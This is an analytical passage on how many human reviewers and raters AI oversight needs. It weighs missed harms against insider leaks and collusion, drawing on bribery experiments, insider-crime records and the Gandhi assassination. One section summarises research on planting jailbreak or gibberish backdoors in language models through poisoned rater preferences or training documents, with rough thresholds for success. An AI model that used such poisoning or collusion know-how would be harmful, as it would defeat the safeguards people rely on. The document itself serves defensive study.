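The one-half comes from their assumption that a coin toss decides the outcome when both the owner and the attacker can sign. They found that better protection for each signature justifies requiring more signatures, since a higher threshold then shuts out the attacker more than the owner. To simplify the algebra, they treat 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as the same rule. For reviewers, the two rules are very different. With *q* at 1 per cent, the chance of a wrongful approval is about one in 3,400 under 2-of-3 and one in 7 million under 4-of-6, but 4-of-6 doubles the number of people who can leak the file.

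For the five reviewers in the table, requiring three approvals minimizes expected loss if a wrongful approval is about as harmful as a wrongful block. Requiring four is better once a wrongful approval is about 100 times as harmful. Requiring all five makes sense only if a wrongful approval is about a million times as harmful, which might be true of a nuclear launch order but not of most chatbot answers.

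### An illustrative review team

Leaks have to go into the same sum. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from any real team. Suppose that an AI system's harmful outputs would do 100 units of damage a year if reviewers missed them all. Each reviewer reads everything, misses 20 per cent of the harmful outputs, independently of the others, and can stop the ones they notice. A leak costs 200 units, and *q* is 1 per cent. To keep the dangers apart, a compromised reviewer in this example leaks but otherwise does the job properly. The expected loss with *n* reviewers is

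100 × 0.2ⁿ + 200 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Reviewers | Loss from missed outputs | Loss from leaks | Total | Total if 10% of harmful outputs are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 17.9 |

Three reviewers give the lowest total expected loss. The second removes 16 units of missed harm and the third removes 3.2, but a fourth removes only 0.64 while adding about 1.9 units of expected loss from leaks. The total falls and then rises as reviewers are added, like the crash risk in Sagan's engine table.

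In the last column, no reviewer can detect 10 per cent of harmful outputs, which might be instructions hidden in computer code. Each reviewer still misses 20 per cent overall, so each must miss one in nine of the detectable outputs. The damage from missed outputs is then 100 × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ), which cannot fall below 10 however many reviewers there are. Two reviewers are now best. An employer who tested each reviewer separately would find a miss rate of 20 per cent in both versions, so could not use the results to decide whether to hire a third.

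The results barely change if compromised reviewers also approve every harmful output. The totals without the blind spot become 22.8, 8.3, 6.8 and 8.1 for one to four reviewers. The amount of harm a leak does matters more. If a leak did less than about 66 units of harm, adding a fourth reviewer would reduce the total, and if it did more than about 327, even the third would increase it.

The best number of reviewers changes slowly with *q*. It is four if *q* is 0.1 per cent, two if *q* is 5 per cent and one if *q* is 10 per cent. An employer who can estimate the rate of betrayal only to within a factor of ten can therefore get the size of the team about right, provided that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

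### Two people watching each other

Bunn's reply to Sagan was that a larger force can pair people up, so that a traitor has a colleague beside them. How good does the colleague have to be? Suppose that each member of a pair catches the other's betrayal, in time to stop it, with chance *d*. A person working alone betrays the job with chance *q*. In a pair, two people might do so, but each succeeds only if the other fails to catch them. If *q* is small and the two never collude, the chance of a successful betrayal is about

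2*q*(1 − *d*)

This is less than *q* only when *d* is greater than one half. If *q* is 1 per cent, a pair who catch each other 30 per cent of the time have a 1.4 per cent chance of a successful betrayal, which is higher than the chance for one person alone. For a pair who catch each other 80 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.4 per cent.

A third person helps if everyone watches independently, because a traitor then has to get past two colleagues. The chance of success is about 3*q*(1 − *d*)², so the trio is safer than one person when *d* exceeds about 42 per cent. But if the two colleagues are always distracted at the same moments, the second adds no protection. The chance of success rises to 3*q*(1 − *d*), and the trio is safer than one person only when *d* exceeds two thirds.

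For reviewers, *d* depends heavily on the type of betrayal. A colleague at the next desk may notice someone photographing a screen, but nobody can catch a reviewer who remembers a name and repeats it at home. For leaks from memory, *d* is therefore close to zero, and a pair is about twice as dangerous as one person. If the second person could watch without seeing the material, they would have nothing to leak, and any *d* above zero would reduce the risk.

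Collusion raises the value of *d* needed to make a pair safer than one person. If a compromised reviewer has a chance *r* of recruiting their partner, *d* must be greater than 1/(2(1 − *r*)). If one recruitment attempt in five succeeds, *d* must exceed 62.5 per cent. If half succeed, even perfect watching leaves the pair no safer than one person.

Threats can defeat a pair without any collusion. In slides from an internship at Sandia National Laboratories, Applegate (2014) described two robberies at places where opening the vault or the doors took two people. In the Brink's-Mat robbery at Heathrow in November 1983, robbers coerced two guards and took £26 million in gold. At the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004, robbers threatened the families of two keyholders. Applegate hypothesized that dividing control between two people improves security against insiders but may weaken it against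 coercion. This seems right for leaks, because a blackmailer can choose whichever person is easier to frighten. It seems too strong for opening a vault, since the robbers still had to control both people, and a single keyholder would have been easier. The robberies do show that one attack can coerce two people, which *q*² leaves out.

### When reviewers do not fail separately

Neither Eyal nor Ray and Saraswathi solve this problem. In Eyal's model, faults are independent, and the paper lists the case of two employees defecting together as future work.

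Suppose that *q* is still 1 per cent, but a tenth of that risk (Jones's proportion for common causes) comes from events that compromise every reviewer at once, such as pressure from a shared employer or the theft of an administrator's password. When all five reviewers must agree, the chance of a wrongful approval rises ten-million-fold, from one in ten billion to one in a thousand. The chance of a leak falls slightly, from 4.9 to 4.5 per cent, because reviewers are now more likely to be compromised in the same year. If every compromise came from a shared cause, five reviewers would leak no more often than one, and requiring all five to approve would give no more protection than requiring one.

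Recruitment has a similar effect on approvals. Without it, the chance that two reviewers who must agree are both compromised is 0.01 per cent. If each compromised reviewer has a one in five chance of recruiting the other, that rises to about 0.4 per cent, which is forty times higher but still less than half the risk from a lone reviewer.

An attacker who picks targets is a bigger problem for the model, because *q* then no longer depends on chance. Suppose that every reviewer has a price, equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000, and that the attacker knows all the prices. Bribing a lone reviewer costs $50,000 on average. With five reviewers, an attacker who wants a leak needs to bribe only the cheapest, who costs about $17,000 on average. If two of the five must approve, the two cheapest together cost $50,000 on average, the same as a lone reviewer, so the four extra people add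 no protection. If all five must approve, the average total is $250,000. Real attackers have to discover the prices by asking, and each person they ask may report them, so these figures overstate how easy it is to corrupt a large team.

Whether a reviewer accepts also depends on the chance of punishment. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) models a group that holds secret data over many rounds and an outside buyer who wants early access. The group's expected penalty is *pf*, where *p* is the chance that someone traces the leak to at least one member and *f* is the fine. The group pays this penalty once, but a single leak can give the buyer access in later rounds. For instance, if a reviewer sells a working login for $5,000 a month and faces a 30 per cent chance of a $100,000 fine, the reviewer comes out ahead on average after six months.

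Extra reviewers may also make a leak harder to trace. If only one person opened a file, investigators know whom to suspect. If five people opened it and investigators can only guess, the chance of naming the leaker drops to one in five, and a $100,000 fine deters no better than a $20,000 fine that the leaker is certain to receive. Marking each reviewer's copy differently would restore some of the deterrent, but it wouldn't help trace what a reviewer leaks from memory.

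### Grimes's estimate of how often people leak

These calculations need a value for *q*, which crime counts rarely provide. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Converting that share into a yearly chance per guard would require knowing how many guards stole nothing.

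The best-known attempt at a rate per person is about conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a plot such as a faked moon landing could stay secret. In the model, *N* people know the secret and each has the same small chance *p* per year of exposing it, on purpose or by accident. One leak is enough. The chance of exposure within *t* years is

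*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ))

For a team of reviewers over one year, this formula gives almost the same result as 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. It is inaccurate for enormous groups because the expression that multiplies *t* can never exceed 1. A secret known to a billion people would have only a 63 per cent chance of coming out in the first year.

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals. The first was PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service studied Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld treatment from them. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist there, exposed. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved the formula for *p*.

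| Secret | People | Years to exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, the 411,000 people NASA employed at its peak would have had a 95 per cent chance of giving away a faked moon landing within 3.7 years. To keep the chance of exposure below 5 per cent, a plot could include no more than 1,257 people for ten years, or 125 for a century.

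Readers soon found a mistake in how Grimes had modelled plots whose members die off. The graphs showed the chance of having been exposed rising and then falling. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment by nmrqip (2016) on the journal's website, compared this to a medical study in which "dead patients spring back into life if you wait long enough". *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula for a changing number of people with one that adds up the risk over time. The results for a constant number of people, including all those above, did not change.

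The data are a bigger problem. In the same thread, Martin Robbins and Richard Tol objected that three cases were too few, and Robbins pointed out that one of the three rates was more than fifty times the other two. Chris Bauch, the paper's handling editor, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence of an argument about the moon landing, where a low rate favours the conspirators, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know the actual rate. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the old rate, converted to weeks.

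*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes the fullest case against the estimate. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many never did. Grimes accepted that this might make the rate too high. But the staff numbers used in the calculation make it too low. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, most of whom may have known nothing about the programme. For the FBI, Grimes used a modern figure for all forensic staff, although the hair-analysis part of the scandal involved 28 examiners. If only those 28 had known, the same calculation would give a rate of 0.44 per cent a year, about 18 times higher.

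Hagen also denies that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, described the NSA's access to the company's data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney spoke out before Snowden too, but little happened until Snowden produced documents. This is a serious objection to using the model against conspiracy theories. For reviewers, it suggests that Grimes's rates are too low, because a leaked conversation can ruin the person who wrote it even if no newspaper reports it.

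Hagen's last argument is weaker. Grimes counted the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when withholding penicillin became indefensible, whereas Hagen argues that the study was unethical from its start in 1932. On that view, thousands of people supposedly kept the secret for 40 years, which Hagen takes as proof that Grimes's analysis fails. But Grimes's own rate gives 6,700 people about a one in three chance of keeping a secret that long, so one such case is not very surprising. Using 40 years instead of 25 lowers the estimate from 4.2 to 2.6 per million.

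For the illustrative team without the blind spot, the best number of reviewers would be eight at the PRISM rate, five at the FBI rate, and three again at the rate for the 28 hair examiners. Even that rate may be too low for a team that handles files worth buying, because Grimes's cases all ended in public exposure, and someone who pays a reviewer for a file has good reason to keep it secret.

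## Experiments on shared approval, bribery and corrupted raters

The danger of having two reviewers depends heavily on *r*, the chance that a compromised reviewer recruits the other one. So far *r* has been a guess, but economists have come close to measuring it with laboratory games in which volunteers play officials and decide, alone or together, whether to do a briber a favour.

Anti-corruption guides often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to agree before a decision takes effect. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schickora (2011) objected that neither theory nor data supported this advice, and tested it on 192 people in Munich.

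The same people played together for ten rounds. In each round, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of play money, worth five cents each, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could refuse the money, or accept it and still be free to return the favour or not. Returning it cost the official 4 units and earned the briber 16, but took 24 from outsiders. In some sessions the outsiders were other participants, and in others the loss came out of a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

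In half the sessions, two officials decided together. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to chat by text. After that, the corrupt option went ahead only if both wanted it.

| Who decided | Corrupt deals that succeeded | Average bribe (units) | Average earnings, after the harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
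| One official with one briber | 25% | 3.18 | €13.13 |
| One official with two bribers in turn | 25% | 3.16 | €12.72 |
| Two officials, each getting the full bribe | 47% | 3.58 | €7.32 |
| Two officials, sharing the bribe | 42% | 4.15 | €9.40 |

Adding a second official nearly doubled the rate of corruption. If two officials each went along with a quarter of the deals and decided independently, both would agree only about 6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25). Sharing the bribe reduced corruption slightly, even though bribers paid more in response. The participants as a whole ended up poorer, because every successful deal cost outsiders more than it earned the people who made it.

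Much of the increase came from officials who gave up their veto. When each official received the full bribe, the two initially disagreed in 32 per cent of cases, and 73 per cent of those still ended in a corrupt deal. When they shared the bribe, they disagreed in 39 per cent of cases, and 53 per cent of those ended in a corrupt deal. If every objector had held out, deals would have succeeded in 24 and 22 per cent of cases respectively, about as often as with a lone official. Even a firm veto would therefore have offered little improvement over a lone official, because officials in pairs were more willing from the start, with about 40 per cent of their first choices favouring the corrupt deal.

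Schickora sorted 132 statements from the chat messages by type and found that only 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others. More than half were about strategy, such as a warning that the briber would pay nothing next time if the officials did not cooperate now. When someone did raise the harm, the partner usually answered with an argument about money, and 82 per cent of those exchanges ended in a corrupt deal.

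These results put *r* at roughly 53 to 73 per cent. Suppose that 1 per cent of reviewers are compromised and that both members of a pair must approve. With *r* at 53 per cent, the pair would wrongly approve an output about as often as one reviewer working alone. With *r* at 73 per cent, it would do so nearly one and a half times as often. But recruiting was unusually easy in this game. The objector could not report anyone, faced no punishment and earned the same as the persuader. No one was risking a career either, and a bribe of 5 units left an official who received all of it only about 55 cents better off. The figures also come from just 28 pairs.

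Lone officials also look more honest in the game than they were, because an official could make a deal fail by keeping the money and doing nothing in return. Pairs were better at building a business relationship. They tended to turn down small bribes and reward large ones, which taught the briber to pay more. Schickora estimates that a bribe of 2 units succeeded about 15 per cent of the time with a lone official and less than 10 per cent with a pair. For a bribe of 10 units, the rates were about 70 per cent and 90 per cent. Someone who buys a leaked file can avoid this kind of cheating by paying on delivery, so the difference between one reviewer and two might be smaller than in the game.

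### Groups that could talk and groups that could not

A larger experiment in China and Germany also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals. *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015) describes the participants as 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai, nearly two thirds of them women. Groups of three played both the bribers and the officials, and their members could talk before agreeing on a decision. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports that groups were more corrupt in both roles and both countries, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone.

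The effect of mixing men and women differed between the countries. In Germany, all-male groups were the most corrupt, while in China mixed groups were. IZA's *Larger all male groups most prone to lying* describes a separate experiment in which all-male groups lied up to 35 per cent more often than other groups of similar size, and having even one woman made a group noticeably more honest. The Chinese result is a good reason not to choose reviewers by sex. All-male groups lied more even when every member was honest individually, so employers who screen people one at a time may learn little about how they will behave as a team.

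Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch added the second person on the briber's side. In their game, two people had to agree before they could offer an official a bribe. This is the four-eyes principle, which Siemens stressed in its internal guidelines after its own bribery scandal. According to Verbel's (2024) summary in *Easier Together*, the second person made no difference when people played once but reduced corruption when they played repeatedly. That is nearly the opposite of what Schickora found. It may be because bribers and officials behave differently, but the games also differed in that Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch did not let the two people talk.

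In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student paper from the University of Passau, Horten (2018) tested whether talking explained the difference. A firm could offer two officials a bribe, and both had to accept for the deal to go through. In one version the officials had 30 seconds to chat before deciding, and in the other they decided in silence. Horten randomly regrouped the 177 participants in each of five rounds.

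| | Silent pairs | Pairs that could chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Both refused | 25% | 38% |
| They disagreed | 50% | 21% |

In the silent pairs, each official accepted the bribe about half the time and both accepted about a quarter of the time, as the multiplication rule predicts. Chatting barely changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it made the two more likely to make the same choice. When both must approve, more agreement means more corrupt approvals. If either official could have approved the bribe alone, chatting would have reduced corrupt approvals, because at least one official accepted in 75 per cent of the silent pairs but only 62 per cent of those that could chat.

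Even the pairs that chatted accepted fewer bribes together than their members did individually (41 per cent compared with 52), so the second official still gave some protection, whereas Schickora's gave none. This may be because Schickora's pairs stayed together for ten rounds, long enough to develop a shared policy towards the briber.

Horten's results should be read with caution, though. The participants played for snacks, and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper. The statistical test treated every decision as independent, although the same people made several of them. The experiment also had no version in which one official decided alone, and that official might have chosen differently from people who knew that someone else had to agree.

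The European rule on face matches, which requires two people to verify a match separately, is closer to Horten's silent version than to the one with chat. The rule might protect less well if the two checkers discussed difficult cases. But discussion may help honest checkers catch mistakes, so an organisation might let them talk only after each has recorded a decision. In Schickora's game, officials recorded a private choice first and many still changed it, so the first answers would have to count, or at least stay on a record that someone else reads.

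### Sharing the blame

Verbel's own experiment suggests that a second person can encourage corruption even without a conversation. Three players each had 100 units. If the corrupt deal went ahead, an official and a citizen each gained 20 and a third person lost 40. In one version, the citizen had to offer a bribe and the official had to accept it. In the other, the official could bring about the same result alone. Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to choose corruption when the citizen had to agree.

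Verbel attributes this to shared responsibility, because people may feel less guilty about harm when someone else took part in the decision. That fits the result, but an official who accepts a bribe also knows that the citizen wants the deal, because the citizen proposed it, while an official acting alone has to guess. Some of the 9 points may therefore reflect a wish to please the citizen, which a second reviewer who had not asked for anything would not create.

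Lambsdorff (2015), in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, gives a similar explanation for why the four-eyes principle fails. Two people who work together come to like each other, so one ignores the other's misconduct and then becomes involved in it. Each can also tell themselves that taking something is acceptable as long as the other does not object. Lambsdorff adds that constant checking signals distrust and can make honest employees care less about doing the right thing. He still considers the principle useful against individual errors, with examples such as bank transfers, vaults and nuclear weapons that need two keys.

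Lambsdorff's conclusion that the principle does not reduce corruption now looks too strong. It rests on Schickora's experiment and the China-Germany study, and people could talk to each other in both. Later work by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch suggests that the principle does reduce corruption, at least when decisions are repeated. In Horten's study, pairs who did not talk let through only half as many bribes as their members accepted.

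### Why pairs lie together

Bribery games always include a briber, which makes it hard to separate the officials' influence on each other from the briber's influence on them. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) describes a simpler game, in which pairs of people in Germany rolled dice in private. The first person rolled and reported a number. The second saw that number, rolled another die and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, each person received that number of euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each. If they differed, neither received anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

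Honest pairs would match one time in six (16.7 per cent). The 20 pairs in the main version reported a match 81.5 per cent of the time. People who played both roles themselves reported one 55 per cent of the time, which is also well above the honest rate but well below the rate for pairs. Half of the second players claimed a match in all 20 rounds, which is practically impossible for an honest player.

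Changing the second player's pay changed how much the pairs lied.

| Second player's pay | Matches reported |
|---|---|
| Same as the first player's | 81.5% |
| €6 for any match | 76.5% |
| €1 for any match | 61% |
| €1 whatever happened | 41.5% |

With a fixed wage, second players gained nothing by lying, yet the pairs still reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would have. Some second players were apparently willing to lie just to help the other person. But the fixed wage reduced the total paid out from €8.56 to €2.80 a round. If an organisation gives two reviewers a shared bonus for each case they approve, both gain by approving cases without proper scrutiny, even if nobody outside bribes them. Paying the second reviewer the same amount whatever the decision would remove that incentive, but not the wish to help a colleague.

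The second players also responded to their partners' lies. Five of the 20 first players reported a six every time, which their partners must soon have recognised as lying. All five of those partners then claimed a match every time, compared with only five of the other 15 second players. Weisel and Shalvi think that people take a partner's obvious lie as an invitation to join in. This could be a safer way for a compromised reviewer to recruit a colleague than an open offer, because a string of bad approvals can pass for carelessness if the colleague complains.

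Weisel and Shalvi repeated parts of the experiment with 236 people in the United Kingdom and found similar levels of lying. Doubling the payments made no difference. Adding £2 to every payment, so that people earned something even without a match, seemed to reduce lying among pairs with shared rewards, but the evidence was weak.

Other researchers have since used the game many times. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 123 experimental treatments, covering 21 games and 10,923 participants. It confirmed that people lie more when their partners lie and as a game goes on. It also found more lying when the rewards were higher, which Weisel and Shalvi had not, and less when lying harmed someone outside the group. Groups were less dishonest in field studies than in the laboratory, so the laboratory figures may be too high for a workplace.

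The two-person dice game supplied 68,500 of the 87,771 decisions, or 78 per cent, so this pooled evidence is less varied than the number of games suggests. Another game looks much more like bribing a reviewer, but only 144 pairs had played it. In that game, one player rolls a die and says whether it matched a target, and a second player checks whether the claim is true. Before the check, the first player can offer the checker money, which the checker receives only by approving the claim.

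Talking seems to matter for lying as it does for bribery. Aarhus University's *Communication increases collaborative corruption* describes two experiments in which people who could talk to each other cheated more together, even when they could only make small talk and not discuss the task. Mathilde Tønnesen, who conducted the study with colleagues, says in Aarhus University's *Communication encourages groups to cheat* that this somewhat surprised her. If the result holds among employees, a ban on discussing cases would not be enough to keep two reviewers independent. They might have to be strangers, or at least change partners often. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that cheating together also brought leaders and subordinates closer and built trust between them.

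Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group not just the individual* reports an online game in which more than 700 people in the UK could earn money by misreporting their taxes. Those who shared rewards with a group were no more dishonest than those who played alone, most likely because they could not communicate. The researchers also compared punishing only the cheat with punishing the whole group, and group punishment may be the stronger deterrent. It could backfire among reviewers, because an honest reviewer who would be punished for a colleague's leak has a reason not to report it.

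All these games leave out finding a partner, which is the most dangerous step for a real conspirator. The experimenter supplies one, and each player can see that the other faces the same temptation. An employee who suggests selling a file does not know whether the colleague will agree or report it to security. Students playing for a few euros also don't risk losing a salary or professional reputation, or getting a criminal record. These differences probably make *r* lower at work than in Schickora's game. But colleagues may have years to get to know each other, and an outside buyer may offer far more than 55 cents.

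### Whether honest raters dilute a corrupted one

Raters usually do not need a colleague's agreement. A developer pools their labels and trains a model on all of them. Experiments on tampered training data give some reasons to think that one corrupted rater among twenty could matter, even if, as Bunn argued, one traitor among twenty guards hardly matters in a gunfight.

In an early study, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr considered a malicious rater who wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Developers commonly use raters' preferences to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will like, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Rando and Tramèr found that tampering with half a per cent of the preferences seriously damaged the reward model, but getting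 the backdoor into the finished chatbot took about 5 per cent. One rater supplies 5 per cent of the preferences if twenty raters share the work equally, but only 1 per cent if a hundred do. On this evidence, adding honest raters does dilute the influence of a corrupted one.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions reported that the number of bad documents in training data may matter more than their share of it. They trained models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish. About 250 bad documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

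Both studies varied the data, not the number of staff, so applying their results to an added rater is an inference. The risk also depends on whether a larger team labels more data or divides the same amount among more people. Suppose each rater produces 1,000 labels and has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised, and the team grows from ten to a hundred because the developer wants more data. If an attack requires 5 per cent of the labels, at least five of the hundred raters must be compromised, which has a probability of about 0.3 per cent. If it requires only 250 labels, one compromised rater is enough, and the probability of having at least one is 63 per cent.

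Now suppose the total stays at 10,000 labels and an attack needs 250 of them. The risk first rises and then falls as more raters share the work.

| Raters | Labels each | Compromised raters needed | Chance that the team has enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 9.6% |
| 40 | 250 | 1 | 33% |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 25 | less than 0.01% |

Spreading the work among a thousand people almost removes this danger, but it also gives all of them access to users' conversations. The figure of 250 is for documents used in a model's initial training, so it isn't an estimate of how many ratings an attacker would need.

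Clean data might even help an attacker. If honest raters' examples contrast with the tampered ones, they might teach the model to behave normally except when the trigger appears. It is unclear whether this would happen in practice, because ordinary ratings may not contrast with the tampered ones in the right way. The largest commercial models may also respond to tampering differently from the smaller ones in the 2025 experiments.

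A developer can protect some labels by giving each answer to three raters and keeping the majority's choice. A single corrupted rater is then outvoted whenever the other two are right, but three people have read the conversation instead of one. Voting doesn't protect all of the raters' work. Gemini's raters also suggest better answers, and an answer written by one person goes unchecked unless somebody else reviews it. Researchers could test the effect of team size directly by giving teams of different sizes the same labelling job, secretly telling one member of each team to mislabel, and comparing the resulting models.

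## Records of guards and other trusted people who turned

Real cases are better evidence than laboratory games of what insiders will do, though much worse evidence of how often they do it.

In the late 1980s the US Department of Energy wanted to know how an insider might help someone steal nuclear material. Very few people had tried, at least on the public record, so for *Insider Crime* (1990), a study for the research institute RAND, Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues looked at bank robberies, art thefts, embezzlement and other ordinary crimes instead. They began with 97 incidents from earlier RAND databases, press reports and similar sources. They dropped 22, mostly because they could find out too little about them, and another 13 because the employers would not talk to them, which left 62. Most of these employers were banks and armoured-car companies, which seemed to fear bad publicity.

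| Who took part | Crimes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One insider alone | 18 | 29% |
| One insider with outsiders | 24 | 39% |
| Several insiders with outsiders | 8 | 13% |
| Several insiders and nobody else | 12 | 19% |

About half of the insiders whose age RAND could establish were under 30. Among those whose length of service it knew, 28 per cent had worked for the employer for less than a year and 20 per cent for more than ten years. One armoured-car guard disappeared with $200,000 after two weeks in the job. RAND did not know how many of the employers' honest staff were also new, so this is at most weak evidence for Bunn's worry about hurried hiring.

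Nearly all the insiders wanted money. Even in the two armoured-car robberies for extremist groups, one white supremacist and one Puerto Rican separatist, the insider was promised payment. In the 32 cases where insiders worked with outsiders, the insider had suggested the crime in 12 and the outsider in 9, and RAND could not tell in the other 11. They already knew each other in 19 of the 32. In many of these crimes, therefore, the insider went to a friend or relative with an idea, rather than being picked out and bribed by a criminal as in the calculation with reviewers' prices.

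### Where two well-known figures come from

Bunn and Sagan disagreed in 2004, but ten years later they wrote the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to insider threats together. They report the 41 per cent figure for thefts by guards, and also that conspiracies of insiders made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database. They cite RAND's study for both figures.

RAND found that guards took part in nine crimes with outsiders, two conspiracies among insiders and four crimes by people acting alone. Those 15 crimes would be 41 per cent of about 37 at guarded places. But most of the guards in RAND's list of cases worked for armoured-car companies, where guards collect, drive and deliver the money themselves rather than being added to watch someone else handle it. In one case a guard drove off with $1.85 million while his partner was away from the truck. The 41 per cent figure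 is good evidence that guards steal, but it can't show whether they steal more often than clerks with the same access would, or whether a site with more guards loses more.

The second figure does not match RAND's counts, in which insiders conspired without any outsider in 12 of the 62 crimes (19 per cent). Bunn and Sagan also count the Northern Bank robbery as a conspiracy of insiders, although an outside gang organised it. On that broader definition, the eight crimes in which several insiders worked with outsiders also count, which raises the share to 32 per cent.

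The correction matters because many security systems are designed to handle only one insider. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which most called a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Nearly a third of the crimes in RAND's collection involved several insiders.

It also suggests that the independence assumed in most of the earlier calculations is badly wrong for some workplaces. At one branch of the US Federal Reserve, 11 of the 16 employees in the coin department belonged to a ring that stole more than $60,000 over two years. Suppose that one employee in ten is a thief, which is surely too many, and that each becomes one independently. The chance of at least 11 thieves among 16 employees is then about one in 37 million. There are many departments, and RAND was looking for ones with thefts, but these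 employees still almost certainly recruited each other.

### Colleagues who joined in or kept quiet

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that in most of the 12 crimes by groups of insiders, each person already had access to the goods without the others' help, and the group served as "psychological reinforcement". This fits the dice games, in which pairs lied more than people playing alone. Ten of the 12 crimes lasted for an extended period, while most of the crimes with outsiders were over in a single operation.

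One of these groups defeated a rule much like double approval. At a US post office, clerks counted their cash at the end of the day and a head supervisor signed the totals as correct. The supervisor agreed to overlook shortages, and eight employees took part in a $104,500 fraud. The supervisor's signature protected the post office only while the supervisor was honest, and afterwards it probably made the false totals more convincing.

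Other colleagues refused to take part but did not report the crime. An airline cargo agent planned a robbery of nearly $6 million in cash and jewels with a second employee, who backed out and then accepted $10,000 to keep quiet. Baggage handlers at another airline who smuggled cocaine intimidated the co-workers who had heard about it. The head cashier of a state treasury, who embezzled $1.5 million, transferred anyone who began to learn too much about how the department worked.

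These cases help only a little in estimating *r*, the chance that a compromised reviewer recruits a partner. The cargo agent's partner refused, but refusals are rarely recorded. When an employee hints at a theft and a colleague laughs it off, no crime follows and nobody writes it down, so a collection of crimes makes recruitment look easier than it is.

These cases give more information about *d*, the chance that a colleague catches a betrayal in time. Ten of the crimes committed with outsiders took place in front of other employees, who suspected nothing, and several of these lasted for years. Leonid Smirnov took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992. According to Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, he took a little at a time while his colleagues were out of the room.

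A colleague who had stayed in the room might have stopped Smirnov, and RAND's cases also give Bunn's side of the argument some support. RAND identified eight crimes that might not have happened if more than one person had been responsible for the goods. In one, an electronics company left a guard alone with a warehouse of microchips, and the guard invited a gang to take $2.7 million worth. But a second person can fail to prevent a theft without being disloyal. A guard at a Chicago armoured-car company persuaded the two colleagues on duty to leave the building, then let in six accomplices who helped take $4.3 million.

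### The bodyguards of Indira Gandhi

In June 1984 the Indian army entered the Golden Temple at Amritsar, the holiest shrine of the Sikhs, to remove armed separatists. Many Sikhs were outraged, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi received death threats. Officials sent more guards to her residence. According to Bunn and Sagan's guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the head of her personal security later admitted that the aim had been to stop an attack from outside, and that nobody had expected one from within the house. Other officials had suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because she could not claim to be secular while removing people of one community from her own home.

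Two of the guards were Beant Singh, a long-standing bodyguard and a favourite of Gandhi's, and Satwant Singh, a constable who had recently joined. The Supreme Court's judgment, *Kehar Singh & Ors vs State (Delhi Admn.)* (Oza, 1988), describes how they arranged to stand together. Beant Singh swapped duties with another officer. Satwant Singh said he had dysentery and got himself moved to a sentry booth near a latrine. This put both men at a gate that she was due to pass on the morning of 31 October, on her way to a television interview.

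She walked towards them with a head constable just behind, shading her with an umbrella, and another police officer close by. Beant Singh fired five shots from his revolver and Satwant Singh fired 25 from his carbine. Border police then seized both men.

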